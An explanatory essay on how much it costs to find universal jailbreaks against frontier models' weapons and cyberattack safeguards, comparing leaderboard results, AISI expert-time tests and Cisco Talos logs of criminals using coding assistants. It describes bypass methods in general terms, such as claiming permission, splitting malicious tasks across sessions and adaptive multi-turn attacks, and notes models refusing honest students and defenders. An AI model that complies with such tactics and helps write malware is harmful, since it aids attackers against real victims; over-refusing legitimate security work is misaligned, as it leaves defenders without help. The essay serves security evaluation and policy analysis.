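Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents. An attacker tries every candidate jailbreak on 8 requests, and 1 in 5 does well enough to be tried on 95 more, for an average of 27 attempts per candidate (8 + 0.2 × 95). If 1 candidate in 100 is universal, finding one takes 2,700 attempts on average and costs $54. If the successful candidates are so similar that only half count as distinct, the estimate doubles to $108.

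With real prices and success rates, the method gives these costs:

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Computer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

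FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of only $24 for computer attacks with Grok, apparently because it uses the simple average. It also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. The full results contradict this, since no candidate was universal for biology on any of the four models.

Developers seem to have put the most effort into safeguards for biology. The experienced tester's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model was no better protected in the other domains. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests another reason for the stronger protection in biology: a developer can block a category of requests more easily when few honest people need the answers.

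### What "over $14,200" means

When every candidate fails, there are no successes to divide by, so Timm and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the cost per success. If the true success rate were 3 in 1,000, then 1,000 candidates would all fail about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. The $14,200 is what an attacker would expect to pay per success if the rate were exactly 3 in 1,000.

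The true cost of finding a universal jailbreak of this kind could be $15,000 or $1 million, or there may be none to find. All 12 lower bounds in the table are the same, so they can't show whether Fable is better protected than Sol. A larger test with no successes would raise the bound even if the safeguards had not changed.

The bound applies only to an attacker who searches as Timm and colleagues did, without methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. Those methods cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. Adapting can make a large difference. In Cisco's tests of 15 models, between 2% and 65% of attacks succeeded with a single message, depending on the model, and between 8% and 88% succeeded over several messages, according to Geller in *Leading AI models are more vulnerable to malicious prompts than vendors claim*.

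The dollar figures could be too low because they cover only the fees for using the model. An attacker without FAR.AI's software would also have to build something similar, and would need new accounts whenever the provider closed the old ones. The figures could also be too high, because the automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people had checked, and 33% of those in biology. Some candidates counted as failures may therefore have been universal jailbreaks, which makes the perfect record in biology a little less convincing.

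Clymer and colleagues' novice could afford $14,200. The leaderboard alone therefore doesn't show that Fable or Sol would stop him, but it leaves little doubt that he could afford to break Grok's safeguards in four of the five domains.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI has turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the tested jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Fable and Sol withstood the tests, while Grok and Gemini fell short.

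Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. They consider failing it more informative, because other companies already use publicly described defences that would have prevented the failure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make meeting the standard a condition for buying a model.

The test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would meet the standard. Fable got its result with an unusually large safety margin and an extra filter that Anthropic had added after the June dispute. A complete solution must also answer harmless requests. The leaderboard doesn't measure how many of these each model refuses, which a buyer would need to know.

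Fable's and Sol's results took a long time. Anthropic introduced its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of defence to ChatGPT Agent that July. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards.

More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

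### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how hard a jailbreak is by how much expert time it takes. In one comparison, its testers attacked the biology safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours, and the testers had to invent a new jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, AISI researcher Davies reports similar gaps between kinds of misuse, with jailbreaks taking five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

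In 2026 the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

Timm and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have patched the weakness by then, or the researchers' fixed list of candidates may have missed something that a person could find by experimenting. The security company Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, AISI found universal jailbreaks for computer attacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI patched the ones it was told about, and AISI expected further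 testing to find similar ones.

At $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200, much less than $14,200. But few people have these skills, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its own staff. Its figures are therefore closer to what a well-funded criminal group would face than to what a lone amateur would.

A successful jailbreak also gives the attacker most of the model's capabilities. The answers AISI obtained from jailbroken models were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards. Earlier researchers had found that jailbreaking made answers worse, which would have provided further protection, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this loss disappears as models become more capable.

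Once an expert who spent seven hours finding a jailbreak shares it, other attackers no longer need to spend that time. Providers do fix widely shared prompts, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to work less well and wrote their own versions. An attacker who understands why an old jailbreak worked can do the same.

### What real attackers typed

Testers try to get answers that a developer has worked hard to block, but many criminals ask for help that is less strictly blocked. In August 2026 the research group Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. The attackers had used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini to write malware and look for software flaws, and one had built a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency.

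Talos concluded that the guardrails "did not provide much protection" across models and companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. The researchers found no sophisticated techniques. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* quotes them as writing that most attackers simply claimed to have permission and the model complied.

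This seems hard to reconcile with the leaderboard, where models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood 1,500 candidates. The most likely explanation is that the requests differed. Timm and colleagues chose ones with little legitimate use, whereas attackers often want help that programmers and security testers also ask for every day. In *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026), Nick Biasini of Talos said that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do such work for a living.

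Campbell and colleagues found the opposite among honest users. The models they tested refused students *more* often when the students said they had permission. Those models were older and the tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that models have been treating claims of permission inconsistently, which hinders defenders and does little to inconvenience criminals.

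Many of the criminals in the logs got past the safeguards with almost no effort. Some used accounts stolen from companies, so they didn't pay for the model either. But the logs come from attackers who were careless enough to expose them, and people who gave up after a few refusals would have left little to find, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often safeguards work.

Getting past the safeguards didn't make everyone an effective attacker. Axios reports that experienced hackers benefited from automating the search for unknown flaws, while novices could produce tools but struggled to do much with them. One hacker, whom Talos judged to be a novice or intermediate programmer, used AI to turn public information about a serious flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. He scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54.

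### The least protected model

An attacker can choose among models. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon, and could use any of the four models on the leaderboard, can expect to pay about $102, the price of breaking Grok. If Anthropic made Fable ten times harder to break, this person would still pay $102. If SpaceXAI and Google brought their safeguards up to the level of the other two companies, the lowest price would rise to more than $14,200. For tasks that all four models can do, the companies with the weakest safeguards can therefore add the most protection.

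According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently. It connects his change of mind with technical advances such as models that reason before they answer. He still says the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

For difficult tasks, safeguards on the best model can matter even if its competitors have none. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. An attacker who could get past the safeguards on Sol but not those on Astra would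 have been unable to take control of those systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 in computing fees, with its safeguards switched off. If a jailbreak for such a model cost $14,200, a criminal attacking one company would pay $14,368. If the criminal attacked 100 companies before the provider noticed, the average cost per company would fall to $310. Expensive jailbreaks therefore discourage someone with one small target much more than a gang with many, unless the provider detects the attacks and closes the weakness quickly.

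Open-weight models demand less effort from an attacker who can wait for one to match the leading hosted models. Davies found them about 15 times easier to break than hosted models. AISI adds that the developer can't repair a weakness in copies people have already downloaded. The protection on a leading hosted model therefore lasts, at most, until somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

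AISI's trends report, published in December 2025, cited estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months. In July, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. The security company F5 (2026) wrote in August that the capability gap was still narrowing but the security gap was not.

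If the July estimate also holds for GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation from the average lag over many tasks, and open-weight developers may need longer to match a model that can do original security research.

### What a delay of months is worth

The Zero Energy results suggest that attackers' capabilities can change a lot in a few months. AISI took five months to build the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But the network had no human defenders, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI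 can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but still advised organisations to reconsider their risk assessments.

A delay of this length most helps organisations that can fix their flaws before it ends. Judging by the patching times described earlier, many companies could fix the serious flaws in their applications within four months. Flaws in third-party components last much longer, and users would fix only about a third of them in seven months. A small hospital that relies on such components and has nobody to maintain them would still be exposed to most of the flaws when the open-weight model arrived.

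For biological weapons, a delay of a few months helps less unless governments have already prepared. That is enough time to tighten the screening of DNA orders, but probably not to develop, test and manufacture a new vaccine. So defenders may need a longer delay most in biology, even though that is where hosted models have the strongest safeguards. Removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models could provide a longer delay, if the method works on models much larger than those in the experiments.

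The delay also depends on who the attacker is. A criminal who uses whatever model will help has to use weaker tools in the meantime. An intelligence agency would hardly be delayed, because it may have its own model or enough experts to find a new jailbreak whenever the old one stops working.

Even after an open-weight model catches up with one leading model, attackers who depend on open-weight models will stay some months behind as long as the leading models keep improving and their safeguards hold. Defenders benefit from this lag only if they can use the leading models. Where the same safeguards block their work, as they still did for Daybreak Blue customers using OpenAI's strongest general models in November 2026, defenders have to work with older models too.
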